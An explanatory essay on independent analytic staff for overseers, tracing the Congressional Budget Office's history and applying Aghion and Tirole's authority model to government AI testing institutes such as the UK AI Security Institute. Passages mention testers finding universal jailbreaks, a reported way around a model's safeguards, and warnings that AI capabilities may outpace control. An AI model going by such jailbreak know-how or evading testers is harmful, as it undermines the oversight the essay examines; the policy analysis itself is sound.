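# Independent analytic staff for overseers, from budget offices to AI testing institutes

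## Why overseers depend on those they oversee for information

Independent analytic staff are experts who work for an overseeing body, produce their own findings, and do not answer to the people they examine. Before 1974 the United States Congress had no agency with such staff for the federal budget as a whole. Its members held the constitutional power to tax and spend, but they voted on budgets using estimates and forecasts from government agencies and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office. Alice Rivlin, the first director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), recalled in a speech published by Brookings as *40th Anniversary of the Congressional Budget Office* that members were often suspicious of what the executive branch told them but had no agency of their own to ask for a second estimate. She said the President "pretty much called shots on budget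 priorities".

A senator who distrusted an estimate could vote against the bill but had no good way to find the right figure. Congress's reliance on the President for numbers went back to a law that Congress itself had passed. As CBO recounts, the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921 required the President to submit a comprehensive budget every year and established the Bureau of the Budget, which later became OMB.

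### Formal and real authority

An overseer is a person or body, such as a minister, legislature or regulator, with the right to approve, forbid or correct what another body does. The overseen party is that other body, such as an executive agency or a company. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome.

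An overseer can keep the right to decide and still lose control of decisions, without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose an agency proposes a programme and the overseer suspects that a better one exists. The overseer can reject the proposal, but gains nothing without choosing a better alternative, and an overseer who cannot tell the alternatives apart may well choose a worse one. So unless the two sides' aims are flatly opposed, the sensible course is to approve. After enough rounds, the agency's preferences have become policy, even though the overseer approved every decision. Aghion and Tirole point out that overload has the same effect, because a superior with too many proposals to consider has no time to learn about each one and ends up endorsing many that do not serve her.

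An overseer is information-dependent when it can judge the overseen party only by what that party chooses to tell it. Congress had this problem, but it also faced open defiance. President Nixon refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated, a practice known as impoundment, and better estimates would not have stopped him. Congress's own organisation was a further problem. Joyce (2024), in *The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act at 50*, notes that members knew they had no mechanism for considering the whole budget, only separate bills that affected parts of it. The 1974 Act addressed all three problems by creating CBO, restricting impoundment and setting up budget committees in both chambers. CBO's estimates therefore cannot be credited with all of Congress's recovery.

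### What the better-informed side can do with its lead

The overseen party's most obvious advantage is that it selects what to report. In the situation that Aghion and Tirole analyse, the subordinate chooses which part of what he has learned to report. The old budget estimates went beyond omission to slanting. Joyce, a professor of public policy at the University of Maryland, told Waxman (2017), in *This Is Why the Congressional Budget Office Was Created*, that executive agencies tended to find that a bill would cost little if the President liked it and too much if he disliked it. The difference between selecting and slanting hardly matters to a reader with a single source, who cannot check for either.

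The overseen party also frames the options, even when its figures are all correct. Before 1974, the President's budget was the only plan that covered everything. Congress produced "the uncoordinated sum of the spending consequences of all these laws", a phrase that Joyce takes from an earlier scholar. Members could raise or cut individual lines, but they were still amending the President's plan.

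Overseers also depend on getting information in time to act on it. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of company directors and outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the document if they wait for it to arrive before getting involved. AI testing offers a more recent example. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside a government department, tests new AI models. On 1 September 2026 the American company Anthropic launched its model Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without letting AISI test it first, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. It was the first Anthropic model to miss the institute's pre-release tests. AISI's staff may still study it if Anthropic agrees, but only after the launch.

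### Four kinds of independent staff

A legislative budget office, such as the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in the United States, works for the legislature and examines the executive's budget proposals and the cost of bills. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*, CBO offers Congress an alternative to information from the Office of Management and Budget, makes no policy recommendations, and issues cost estimates that are only advisory.

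An audit office usually serves the legislature too, but it mainly examines what agencies have done with their money and powers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does this work for Congress. Joyce recounts, for example, that the first Trump administration withheld almost $400 million in aid to Ukraine in 2019, which GAO later found illegal.

An inspector general works inside a single agency, auditing its programmes and investigating misconduct, and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The position is awkward because the inspector is close to the agency's records but equally close to the officials whose conduct may be in question.

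AI testing institutes examine private companies' models for ministers and officials. The British government founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 to test new models before and after release (*Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). Its American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements with companies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its present name and remit.

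The AI institutes fit the pattern least well, partly because they are new and partly because they work closely with the companies whose systems they test. CBO's analysts do not help OMB write the President's budget, whereas the staff of the AI Security Institute count it among their strengths that close collaboration with AI companies lets them "support their safety-related decisions". NIST describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the US government. One practical reason for this closeness is that testers who depend on a company's consent have to be of some use to the company.

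### Frontier AI and the decisions at stake

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that make these models, called developers, train them on very large amounts of data. The trained models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs. Which models count as frontier changes within months. In autumn 2026 they include Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from the American developer OpenAI.

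A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model's capabilities and safeguards before its public release. Testers may set the model tasks in hacking or biology to see how far it gets, or they may attack its safeguards. AISI's staff, for example, record how long they take to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, although the testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. A developer could measure and publish the same thing, but the figure depends on how hard the testers tried, and a minister can question AISI's staff about that far more easily than a company's.

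Five decisions about a frontier model matter most to an overseer. The list below describes the United States and the United Kingdom.

| Decision | What there is to settle | Who settles it now |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether to build a more capable model, and when to pause or stop | The developer |
| Use inside the company | What work the model may do for the developer before outsiders have it | The developer |
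| Release | When outsiders get the model, and which outsiders | The developer, after government tests if it agrees to them |
| Safeguards | Which requests the model refuses, and what monitoring surrounds it | The developer, sometimes with advice from government testers |
| Withdrawal | Whether to restrict a model or take it back after release | The developer, though the US government has used export controls to cut off foreign users |

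A US presidential order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Compliance is voluntary, and officials gained no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised the testing framework in August but has not made it public (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). CAISSI's access also depends on developers' consent. Under its earlier name, CAISI, the centre reached agreements on pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*).

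On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising to monitor their models during training and deployment and to accept audits and third-party evaluations. The accord covers more of the five decisions than the June order did, but its commitments are voluntary, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and the President called the approach "self-policing".

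Britain's position is similar. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI's staff were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, but he did not order them to accept that help.

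Access that depends on developers' consent is uneven. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September but did not do the same for Mythos 5.1 in that period. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company.

Withdrawing a model is the only decision that a government has clearly forced. In June 2026, US officials learned of a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's models and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic then took its most advanced models off the global market for several weeks, according to a Russian-language news report, Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Governments therefore have some powers here, but they acquired them for other purposes, and those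 powers cover only some decisions.

The comparison with Congress before 1974 therefore holds only in part. Congress had formal authority over federal spending but lacked its own numbers, whereas the British and American governments lack much of the information and, for most of the five decisions, the formal authority as well. A testing institute can supply information, but it cannot by itself give ministers authority over decisions that developers now make. Expert staff are still useful before any law grants that authority, because legislators considering whether to claim a power over training or release need to know what the models can do. Without staff of their own, they would have to ask the developers, who have an obvious interest in the answer.

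The usual test, a pre-deployment evaluation, also comes too late to inform earlier decisions about a model. It can inform the decision to release the model and lead to better safeguards, but by then the developer has trained the model and may have been using it in-house for some time. AISI's letter was about this earlier period, and its staff pointed to the accelerating trend of companies using AI to build their next models. An overseer whose experts see a model only just before release learns little about that.

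To give an overseer real authority, independent staff need five things. They need information from their own estimates, audits or tests, because a digest of the overseen party's figures leaves the overseer dependent on that party. They need access to records, people or systems, preferably as a legal right, because even CBO's director cannot always get the data for a cost estimate when confidentiality discussions drag on, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 118-474*. They need protection, because somebody will want to dismiss them, cut their budget or close their office after an unwelcome finding. They need the capacity to finish the work before the decision is due, which means enough money, skill, equipment and time. Finally, they need a route to the decision, so that somebody with the power to change the outcome must take the finding into account while a change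 is still possible.

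## A formal model of what the overseer's own staff changes

In Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority, an overseer who gains expert staff can become better informed and still end up worse off, because the people she oversees change their behaviour when they expect her to check. The usual argument for such staff, that she will know more and so get better decisions, therefore holds only under certain conditions.

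### The model step by step

In the model, the overseer ("the principal" in the paper) has formal authority, and the overseen party ("the agent") looks for projects and carries out whichever one the overseer approves. There are at least three possible projects, which all look alike at the start, and for each side at least one of them would be very bad. An overseer who knows nothing therefore either accepts the agent's recommendation or does nothing, which is worth zero to both sides.

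The overseer's favourite project is worth B to her, and the agent's favourite is worth b to him. Congruence, which Aghion and Tirole write as α, is the probability that the agent's favourite is also the best project for the overseer. In the simplest version of the model, if the two favourites differ, the agent's favourite neither benefits nor harms her. His favourite is therefore worth αB to her on average. Similarly, β is the probability that her favourite is also the best project for him, so her favourite is worth βb to him on average.

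Both sides then investigate. With probability E, the overseer learns what every project is worth, and otherwise it learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. Each can raise its chance of learning by working harder. This takes effort gₚ(E) from the overseer and gₐ(e) from the agent, and each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

If the overseer learns the facts, she picks her favourite and gets B, whatever the agent recommends. If only the agent learns them, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is better for her than nothing. If neither learns anything, nothing happens. The overseer's expected payoff is therefore

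EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

and the agent's is

Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e).

The agent has real authority when he is informed and the overseer is not, so (1 − E)e is the probability that he effectively decides.

Each side works until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. For the overseer, this gives the condition

(1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E)

where gₚ′(E) is the cost of a small increase in E. The left side is what she gains by learning the facts: she gets B if she knows them and αeB, on average, if she relies on the agent. She therefore checks less when congruence is high or when she expects the agent to be well informed. The agent's condition is

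(1 − E)b = gₐ′(e).

His knowledge changes the outcome only when the overseer has none of her own, so he searches less when she checks more. Most of what follows depends on this second condition.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Let B and b both equal 1, let the agent's cost be e²/2, and let the overseer's cost be kE²/2, where k measures how hard it is for the overseer to find things out. Suppose that hiring expert staff lowers k from 2 to 1.5. With these costs, the two conditions reduce to e = 1 − E and E = (1 − α)/(k − α).

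| | α = 0.4, no staff | α = 0.4, staff | α = 0.9, no staff | α = 0.9, staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's chance of learning the facts, E | 0.375 | 0.545 | 0.091 | 0.167 |
| Agent's chance of learning the facts, e | 0.625 | 0.455 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| Agent's real authority, (1 − E)e | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Overseer's net payoff | 0.391 | 0.405 | 0.826 | 0.771 |

In both cases the staff shift real authority away from the agent. The overseer gains from this when congruence is 0.4 and loses when it is 0.9.

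To see why, suppose first that the agent kept searching as hard as before. The overseer's payoff would rise from 0.391 to 0.438 in the low-congruence case (α = 0.4), but only from 0.826 to 0.829 in the high-congruence case (α = 0.9), where her own inquiries seldom lead her to a better project. Once the agent can respond, he searches less, and sometimes neither side finds anything. This lowers her payoff by 0.033 in the low-congruence case, which leaves her a small net gain. In the high-congruence case it lowers her payoff by 0.058, about twenty times what she gained from easier checking, because the agent's favourite project is nearly always the right one and she relies on his search to find it.

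With these costs, the gain becomes a loss once congruence exceeds about 0.47. At α = 0.4 the gain is only 0.014, so the overseer would be worse off if staff salaries came to more than 1.4 per cent of B.

If a much better staff brought k down to 1 or below, the overseer would always learn the facts, the agent would stop searching, and her payoff would be 1 − k/2. (This is an extreme case, because Aghion and Tirole's cost functions rule out complete certainty.) With α at 0.9, k would have to fall below about 0.35 before she did better than with no staff. So when the overseer's and agent's interests are close, a moderately capable staff can leave her worse off than either no staff or one good enough to replace the agent's search.

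Aghion and Tirole also consider an overseer who starts investigating only after the agent has made a proposal, as government testers do when a company brings them a finished model. Her staff then cannot find a project themselves, so she gets nothing if the agent doesn't find one. With the same costs and α at 0.4, hiring staff now lowers her payoff slightly, from 0.402 to 0.395. The advantage of staff in the first version is too small to survive this change, at least with an agent who gives up so easily.

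### Keeping the agent's initiative

Aghion and Tirole suggest that an overseer can limit the damage by building a reputation for restraint. Suppose she deals with many agents over time, and some of their projects would harm her while others are merely not her favourite. If she overrules only the harmful ones, later agents can expect to get their way on the rest and will keep searching. She has to be patient, because in any single case she would do better to overrule the agent whenever she knew of a project she preferred.

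The loss of initiative also depends on what the overseer is checking for. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with a monitoring model, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company funds. In that model, more checking makes the agent behave better, and there is no useful initiative to discourage. An overseer's staff may do both kinds of work, but the worked example fairly describes only the work where nobody yet knows the best course and the agent's search helps to find it.

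Budget audits are closer to the tax inspector's work. Banks modelled them in *Agency Budgets, Cost Information, and Auditing* (1989), with an agency that knows the cost of its services and a legislature that does not. The agency requests a budget. Under one procedure, the legislature can accept the request, reject it, or pay for an audit and then impose a budget equal to the true cost. Under the other, it can respond with a counterproposal, which the agency may accept or refuse. Under both, the legislature audits only if it expects the benefit to exceed the cost.

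This leaves the agency some room to pad its request. Suppose an audit costs 5 and the legislature expects a request of 100 to contain 4 of padding. Auditing would cost more than it is expected to save, so the legislature pays the 100, even though it is fairly sure the request is too high. If permanent audit staff bring the cost of an audit down to 2, auditing the same request becomes worthwhile, and the agency has reason to ask for less. Much of the benefit may therefore come from requests that nobody audits, and adding up the savings from completed audits would miss it. Because the agency already knows its costs, the prospect of an audit can't discourage it from finding them out.

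### When the staff have interests of their own

The worked example treats the staff only as a lower value of k. Real staff have careers that the overseen party may be able to advance. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1986) considered organisations in which a supervisor and an agent can form a coalition against the person at the top. In the working-paper version, Tirole (1985) wrote that such coalitions can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and communication within the hierarchy.

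The condition for an honest report is simple. Suppose that a staff member finds evidence against the agent's preferred project. Let r be what she gets by reporting it, s what she gets by keeping quiet, and t the most that the agent would offer her for silence. She reports only if

r ≥ s + t.

Reporting must leave the analyst at least as well off as silence would, including any side payment t that the agent offers her to stay silent. In the worked example, t can be as high as b, because when the two favourites differ, the agent gets b if the overseer stays ignorant and nothing if the overseer finds out. The side payment need not be money. It could be a future job or, for AI testers, continued access to a developer's models.

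The cost of keeping staff honest therefore depends on how much the agent has at stake, which may be far more than a government can pay. An overseer can raise r by rewarding findings, but it is usually cheaper to reduce t, for example by barring staff from working for companies they have examined, or to reduce s by punishing concealment. Punishment works only if someone else might discover what the staff member hid.

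Collusion of this kind is hard to notice. The agent has no reason to pay for silence about findings that favour his project, so the staff would still report those accurately. The overseer would keep receiving competent work and miss only the findings that should have changed her mind.

An agent can also pay the supervisor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore such payments if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. The danger is therefore greater where tests are expensive and often find nothing, because it is hard to tell whether a supervisor has stopped trying or has looked and found nothing.

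The overseer should not necessarily bind her staff with detailed instructions. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) explains how giving the middle layers of an organisation more discretion can prevent collusion between managers and workers. The result holds only if the collusion reduces the organisation's total output and the people colluding have different information. Whether it applies to a testing institute is an open question, but it is a reason not to assume that tighter rules always make staff more honest.

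### When a second expert helps

Honest staff may still be biased, and an overseer may have no way to check what they tell her. Krishna and Morgan model this problem in *A Model of Expertise* (2001), where a decision maker consults two experts one after the other. Consulting the second expert never helps if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. Even then, a single round of advice never reveals everything. Full revelation becomes possible if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate.

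An institute whose staff shared the developers' enthusiasm for new models would thus add nothing to the developers' own advice, however expert the staff were. A more cautious institute could add something, even if it were too cautious. This applies only to advice that the overseer has to take on trust, because a test result she can have repeated is useful whatever the tester's opinions.

The experts in some of these models also know the truth exactly, which nobody does about a new AI system. In a doctoral thesis, Glynia (2022) studied two experts who receive noisy information. The noise makes full revelation impossible, and even partial revelation requires that the experts be biased in opposite directions and that everyone understand how noisy the information is. The second requirement looks hard to meet in AI testing, where the testers may not know how often their methods miss something.

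Aghion and Tirole also suggest that a principal may do well to hand decisions to an intermediary whose aims lie between hers and the agent's, because the agent will expect fewer reversals and will keep up his initiative. On that argument, some closeness between an institute and the developers might be an advantage. But their intermediary makes the decision, whereas budget offices and AI testing institutes mostly give advice. When a body only advises, its closeness to the developers brings less of this benefit, because the overseer can still overrule the developer whenever she learns enough to want to, and it still has the drawback that Krishna and Morgan identify.

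### The assumptions that matter for frontier AI

None of these papers is about AI, and applying them to AI requires first changing an assumption. The overseer in the worked example has formal authority, which the American and British governments lack for most decisions about frontier models.

Aghion and Tirole also analyse an agent who holds formal authority. If he is informed, he picks his favourite and the overseer cannot stop him. What she knows matters only when he knows nothing and is willing to take her suggestion. With the costs of the worked example the result is extreme. The agent searches until he is certain, the overseer does not investigate at all, and her payoff equals α whether or not she has staff. At a congruence of 0.4, this gives:

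| Overseer's position | Net payoff |
|---|---|
| Formal authority, no staff | 0.391 |
| Staff, no formal authority | 0.400 |
| Formal authority and staff | 0.405 |

The differences are small and depend on the costs chosen, but the pattern makes sense. At this level of congruence, the overseer benefits from a right to decide only if she also has the staff to use it well, and without that right the staff are worth nothing to her in the model. They might still help her judge whether to seek the right, but that choice is already settled in the model. At a congruence of 0.9, she would do best to leave the decision to the agent.

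Congruence will differ from one decision to another, so no single value of α will fit all of AI. Aghion and Tirole expect congruence to be low where a manager's choice has large effects on other parts of the firm. By the same reasoning, it should be low where most of the harm from a developer's choice would fall on outsiders, as it might with a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. It should be higher for faults that mainly annoy paying customers, since the developer already wants to fix those. An overseer with few staff should assign them to decisions where most of the harm would fall on outsiders.

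#### Whether the overseer can verify findings

Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other side can check immediately and without effort, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. Some findings about AI models are close to hard information. If testers get round a model's safeguards, they can record how they did it so that others can repeat the attack. A finding that a model cannot do something dangerous is much softer, because better testers might have got the model to do it.

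In the basic model, a poorly informed overseer approves whatever the agent recommends because the recommendation cannot hurt her. That assumption fits poorly with a frontier model that might cause serious harm. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm the overseer. If information is hard, she can then use her authority without knowing anything herself, by refusing approval until the agent gives her evidence that rules out the harmful project.

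A government with power over releases could do the same, and its staff would then need to check the developer's evidence instead of producing all of it. But hard evidence is lacking for claims like "this model is not dangerous", so the staff would need to be able to judge how thorough the developer's tests had been, and probably run some of their own.

Soft findings also make collusion easier. Testers who hide a weakness can say they looked and found nothing, and the overseer often cannot tell whether this is true.

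#### Whether the developer's effort would fall

The loss in the worked example occurs entirely because the agent searches less when he expects to be overruled. Developers probably would not respond so strongly. A company competing with several others has reasons to build better models, and those reasons have little to do with government testers, especially testers who cannot stop a release. If the company's effort did not change at all, staff could only help the overseer, ignoring their salaries, though they would help her very little when congruence is high.

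The concern is more serious for a developer's search for dangers in its own models. If a discovery might lead a government to block a release, the developer has some reason not to look too hard. But if it expects outside testers to find the problem anyway, it would be better off finding it first. The monitoring model fits this second case, and it fits best where the overseer has stated in advance which tests a developer must run. The overseer can't specify tests for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, so there it depends more on the developer's curiosity. The loss of initiative is therefore a reason for a government to be careful about how it uses its staff's findings, but a weak argument against having the staff.

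Time pressure strengthens the case for staff. Aghion and Tirole consider an overseer who can approve a product now or delay it while she investigates. Leaving aside the discounting of future profits, she should approve at once if

α/(1 − α) ≥ hT

where T is the time until something better replaces the product and h is her initial chance of learning the facts per unit of time. Suppose that a model stays current for six months, that congruence is 0.4, and that an overseer without staff has a 10 per cent chance per month of finding out what she needs to know. The left side is then 0.67 and the right side 0.6, so she should approve without looking. Staff who doubled her chance to 20 per cent would raise the right side to 1.2, and an investigation would be worth the delay. Short product lives make rubber-stamping more sensible for a slow overseer, which is a good reason to have fast staff.

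#### Whether the developer would disclose less

An agent often knows something at the start that would make the overseer's investigation easier. Aghion and Tirole find that when the overseer has formal authority, the agent gains by telling her only if β > e. He gets βb on average if she learns the facts, and eb if she does not, because he must then rely on his own search. A well-informed agent who expects the overseer's choice to suit him badly will therefore keep quiet.

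Suppose that β equals α in the worked example. If both are 0.4, e is 0.625 without staff and 0.455 with them, and the agent withholds what he knows either way. If both are 0.9, adding staff lowers e from 0.909 to 0.833, and the agent then gains by sharing what he knows. A capable staff can thus encourage disclosure, but it does so by leading the agent to cut back his own search.

In the basic model, an agent with formal authority never loses by informing the overseer, because the overseer can only make suggestions. Anthropic's decision to launch Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests does not fit this result, which suggests that developers would freely share their AI models with institutes that cannot block a release. Aghion and Tirole give one possible reason, which is that an agent who is already confident of his own knowledge may not bother to share information if doing so is a burden. Another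 is that a developer's authority is less secure than the model assumes. After the US export controls of June 2026, a company might reasonably worry about what officials would do with a bad test result. We cannot infer Anthropic's actual motive from either explanation.

If the second explanation is partly true, giving governments more power over releases would make developers less likely to disclose information voluntarily, at least where interests diverge, which is also where the overseer most needs the information. A legal right of access would require developers to disclose whatever it covered, but staff would still have to know what to ask for.

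## The Congressional Budget Office: a second estimate for Congress

### The fight with Nixon

In October 1972 Congress passed a clean-water law over President Nixon's veto. Nixon then told the Environmental Protection Agency to release less than half of the money the law provided for sewage works over the next two years. He also withheld funds from other programmes, arguing that Congress could not control its own spending. The Supreme Court ruled against the administration in the clean-water case in February 1975, but Congress had already passed the Budget Act, which Nixon signed in July 1974.

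Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who directed CBO from 2003 to 2005, said in Statecraft's *How to Forecast the American Budget* that impoundments have always been too small to change the budget outlook, and that the quarrel was about power. The Act's new limits on impoundment might have been enough to stop the President from withholding money, but members of Congress also had to answer the charge that they spent without knowing the total.

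CBO opened in February 1975, when Rivlin took office. She decided early that it would make its own economic forecast. According to CBO's *A Profile of the Congressional Budget Office* (1990), in eight of the nine fiscal years from 1982 to 1990 CBO expected the President's proposals to produce larger deficits than the administration claimed, by an average of $22 billion. Almost half of the difference came from CBO's less optimistic economic forecast, so analysts who accepted OMB's forecast and checked only its arithmetic would have missed that part.

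### One estimate from request to publication

In 2003, Congress passed a law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. It had allowed itself $400 billion over ten years for the new benefit, so everyone drafting the bill needed to know what each version would cost.

The law requires CBO to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves, but committees usually ask for an estimate much earlier. Their staff send CBO a draft, get a preliminary figure, change the draft and ask again. CBO says it keeps these figures confidential until the proposal is public because members want to be able to drop an idea without having to defend it.

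The analysts take the bill as written and do not guess how a later Congress might amend it. For a drug benefit, they have to estimate how many people would enrol, which medicines those people would take and at what prices. Some of this information comes from government surveys and agency records. In 2003 drug companies also showed CBO which drugs they were developing and which generic substitutes they expected. CBO signed nondisclosure agreements in return, and Holtz-Eakin said the information improved the estimates enormously. He was glad to hear from companies months before a vote, but assumed that any who came just before it were there to lobby.

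Analysts then estimate how people would respond to the new law. They may use a microsimulation model, which applies the proposed rules to a large sample of individual people or households and adds up the results. They also use statistical regressions and models of the whole economy. CBO says that its analysts routinely combine a model's results with other evidence, since models often miss some of a bill's effects. Occasionally they have no model. When Congress wanted to back up private insurers against terrorist attacks, Holtz-Eakin's staff had to estimate the cost of unknown attacks in unknown places, using their judgement and research into past attacks.

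CBO consults outside experts at several points, including academics, industry representatives and officials. It also has a Panel of Economic Advisers and a Panel of Health Advisers, and it considers whether panel members' political activities or financial interests might sway them. CBO does not have to follow any of this advice, and it takes sole responsibility for the result.

CBO measures a bill's cost against a baseline, its projection of revenue and spending if current laws generally stay in place. It normally freezes the baseline while Congress works on the year's bills, even if the economy changes. Holtz-Eakin said that this keeps the ranking of proposals consistent, and that ranking them correctly matters more than forecasting well. A cost estimate, known in Washington as a score, can therefore be useful even if it predicts a bill's actual cost poorly.

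For changes to income, payroll and most other taxes, CBO must use figures from the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT), a separate congressional body. Reviewers at several levels of CBO check the estimate before it goes to the bill's sponsor and the committees. CBO puts it on its website soon afterwards. The estimate usually covers five or ten years and includes an explanation of how the analysts arrived at it. They aim for the middle of the range of likely outcomes.

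The estimate for the drug benefit was $395 billion, just under the limit. Joyce's paper for Brookings, *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age*, defends such close matches, which critics often find suspicious, as a welcome result of the exchange between drafters and analysts. That seems right, since a committee that can ask for a new figure after every change will naturally stop when it gets under the limit.

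Medicare's chief actuary had estimated that earlier versions would cost more than $500 billion, but his superior stopped him from telling Congress before the vote. CBO's independence did not help Congress discover this disagreement, because CBO's own estimate was lower. CBO's estimate was also more accurate, since the benefit cost less than either had projected.

#### The rules that give a score its force

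CBO's estimates are advisory, but Congress uses them to enforce its budget resolution, which sets limits for committees. If a bill breaks a limit, a member can raise a point of order, an objection that stops the bill unless the chamber waives it. In the Senate, a waiver often takes 60 votes. The Budget Committees judge whether the bill complies, normally by using CBO's estimate.

According to the 1990 profile, CBO's estimates of federal costs often affected what happened to a bill, because committees needed them to show that they were within their limits. CBO also estimated what bills would cost state and local governments, but Congress almost always ignored those figures. The profile says this was because the state and local figures were "only informational" and constrained nobody. A difference in independence or reputation cannot explain it, because the same office produced both sets of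 estimates. In 1995 Congress let members raise a point of order against bills that impose large unfunded costs on the states.

### The staff, the director and the rule against recommendations

CBO is small for the work it does. Swagel (2026), in *The Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*, reported that the agency had 274 positions in March 2026 and a budget of $74.75 million for the year. In 2025 its staff produced 779 cost estimates for authorizing bills, which create or change programmes, and 196 for appropriation bills, which fund them. They also answered thousands of requests for technical help.

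Phillip Swagel, the current director, expected the office to shrink to about 268 positions during 2026. Payroll costs were rising, and after intruders got into some of CBO's email in autumn 2025, the office planned to spend more than $7.1 million on cybersecurity in one year. For 2027 he asked for $76.3 million, about 85 per cent of it for pay and benefits, which would fund 285 employees.

The Speaker of the House and the President pro tempore of the Senate jointly appoint the director after considering recommendations from the two Budget Committees. Directors serve four-year terms, can be reappointed, and can stay on until a successor takes over. The Act requires them to be chosen without regard to party, but directors do have political backgrounds. Holtz-Eakin came straight from George W. Bush's White House, and he recalled that Democrats thought his arrival put CBO in danger. The director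 hires all other staff on professional competence alone, and most are economists or policy analysts with advanced degrees.

Rivlin also decided that CBO would not make policy recommendations. CBO says this is because policy choices involve value judgements, which are for elected members to make. The rule is also practical, because both parties use the same analysts, and a member who had just watched CBO recommend against her bill would have little reason to trust its estimate of the next one. The drawback is that a score estimates a programme's effect on the budget but usually leaves members to work out whether the programme is worth it.

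### Getting data out of the agencies

Section 201(d) of the Budget Act requires executive agencies to give CBO whatever its director decides is necessary for its work, "other than material the disclosure of which would be a violation of law". The exception causes most of the trouble, because separate laws protect tax records, census returns and other sensitive data.

CBO's analysts often just ask agencies for data. CBO's *The Congressional Budget Office's Access to Data From Federal Agencies* (2021) describes regular informal contact with agency staff, whose responsiveness depends on personal relationships, how busy they are and how interested the agency is in answering Congress. Delays are more common when CBO is estimating a proposal that the agency opposes. This is a mild form of information dependence, in which the agency does not have to refuse a request because a few extra layers of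 review may delay the data until after the vote.

CBO usually needs a written agreement to obtain sensitive data, and it had more than 20 such agreements in 2021. Each took its staff 5 to 60 hours of work, but the two sides took anywhere from less than a month to five years to agree. CBO therefore uses such data mainly for long-running projects, and less often for bills with a deadline. During a House debate in April 2024, a speaker complained that renewing one agreement with the Social Security Administration had taken over a year (Congressional Record, 2024).

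Congress responded with the *Congressional Budget Office Data Sharing Act*. It entitles CBO to data "with or without written agreement", according to *The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) Data Sharing Act*, a fact sheet by the House Budget Committee Democrats. The Democrats hoped the clearer wording would speed up negotiations. The bill became law in 2024, but a year later CBO (2025) still listed slow agencies and gaps in its legal authority among its main difficulties.

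One of those gaps was a side effect of a change in how the Department of Education gets its data. For years the department had given CBO data on the incomes of students with federal grants and loans. In summer 2024 it began to get some of this information directly from the tax authorities, which made it federal tax information. CBO may use such information only for purposes named in the tax code, and student aid is not one of them. Swagel told Congress that from spring 2026 the loss would significantly weaken CBO's analysis of these programmes, and he asked it to amend the tax code. The Budget Act does not let CBO sue for records, as GAO can, but a lawsuit would not have helped here because the department was following the law.

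### The Clinton health plan, 1993–94

President Clinton proposed to guarantee health insurance to all Americans, mostly by requiring employers to pay towards it. His administration expected the plan to reduce federal deficits by $59 billion between 1995 and 2000. In February 1994 CBO estimated that the plan would increase them by $74 billion. CBO also concluded that the compulsory premiums belonged in the federal budget, which made it easier for opponents to call them a tax. Over a longer period CBO expected the plan to lower both the deficit and the nation's health spending, but this finding attracted less attention.

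Neither chamber ever voted on the plan, and the Senate's leaders gave up on health reform in September 1994. Insurers had advertised heavily against the plan and Democrats were divided among several rival bills, so Holtz-Eakin overstated CBO's role when he said that it "blew up" the plan. But after CBO's estimate, the White House could no longer claim that the plan would pay for itself within a few years. Democrats could not easily dismiss the estimate as a partisan attack, because CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, owed his appointment to a Democratic Congress.

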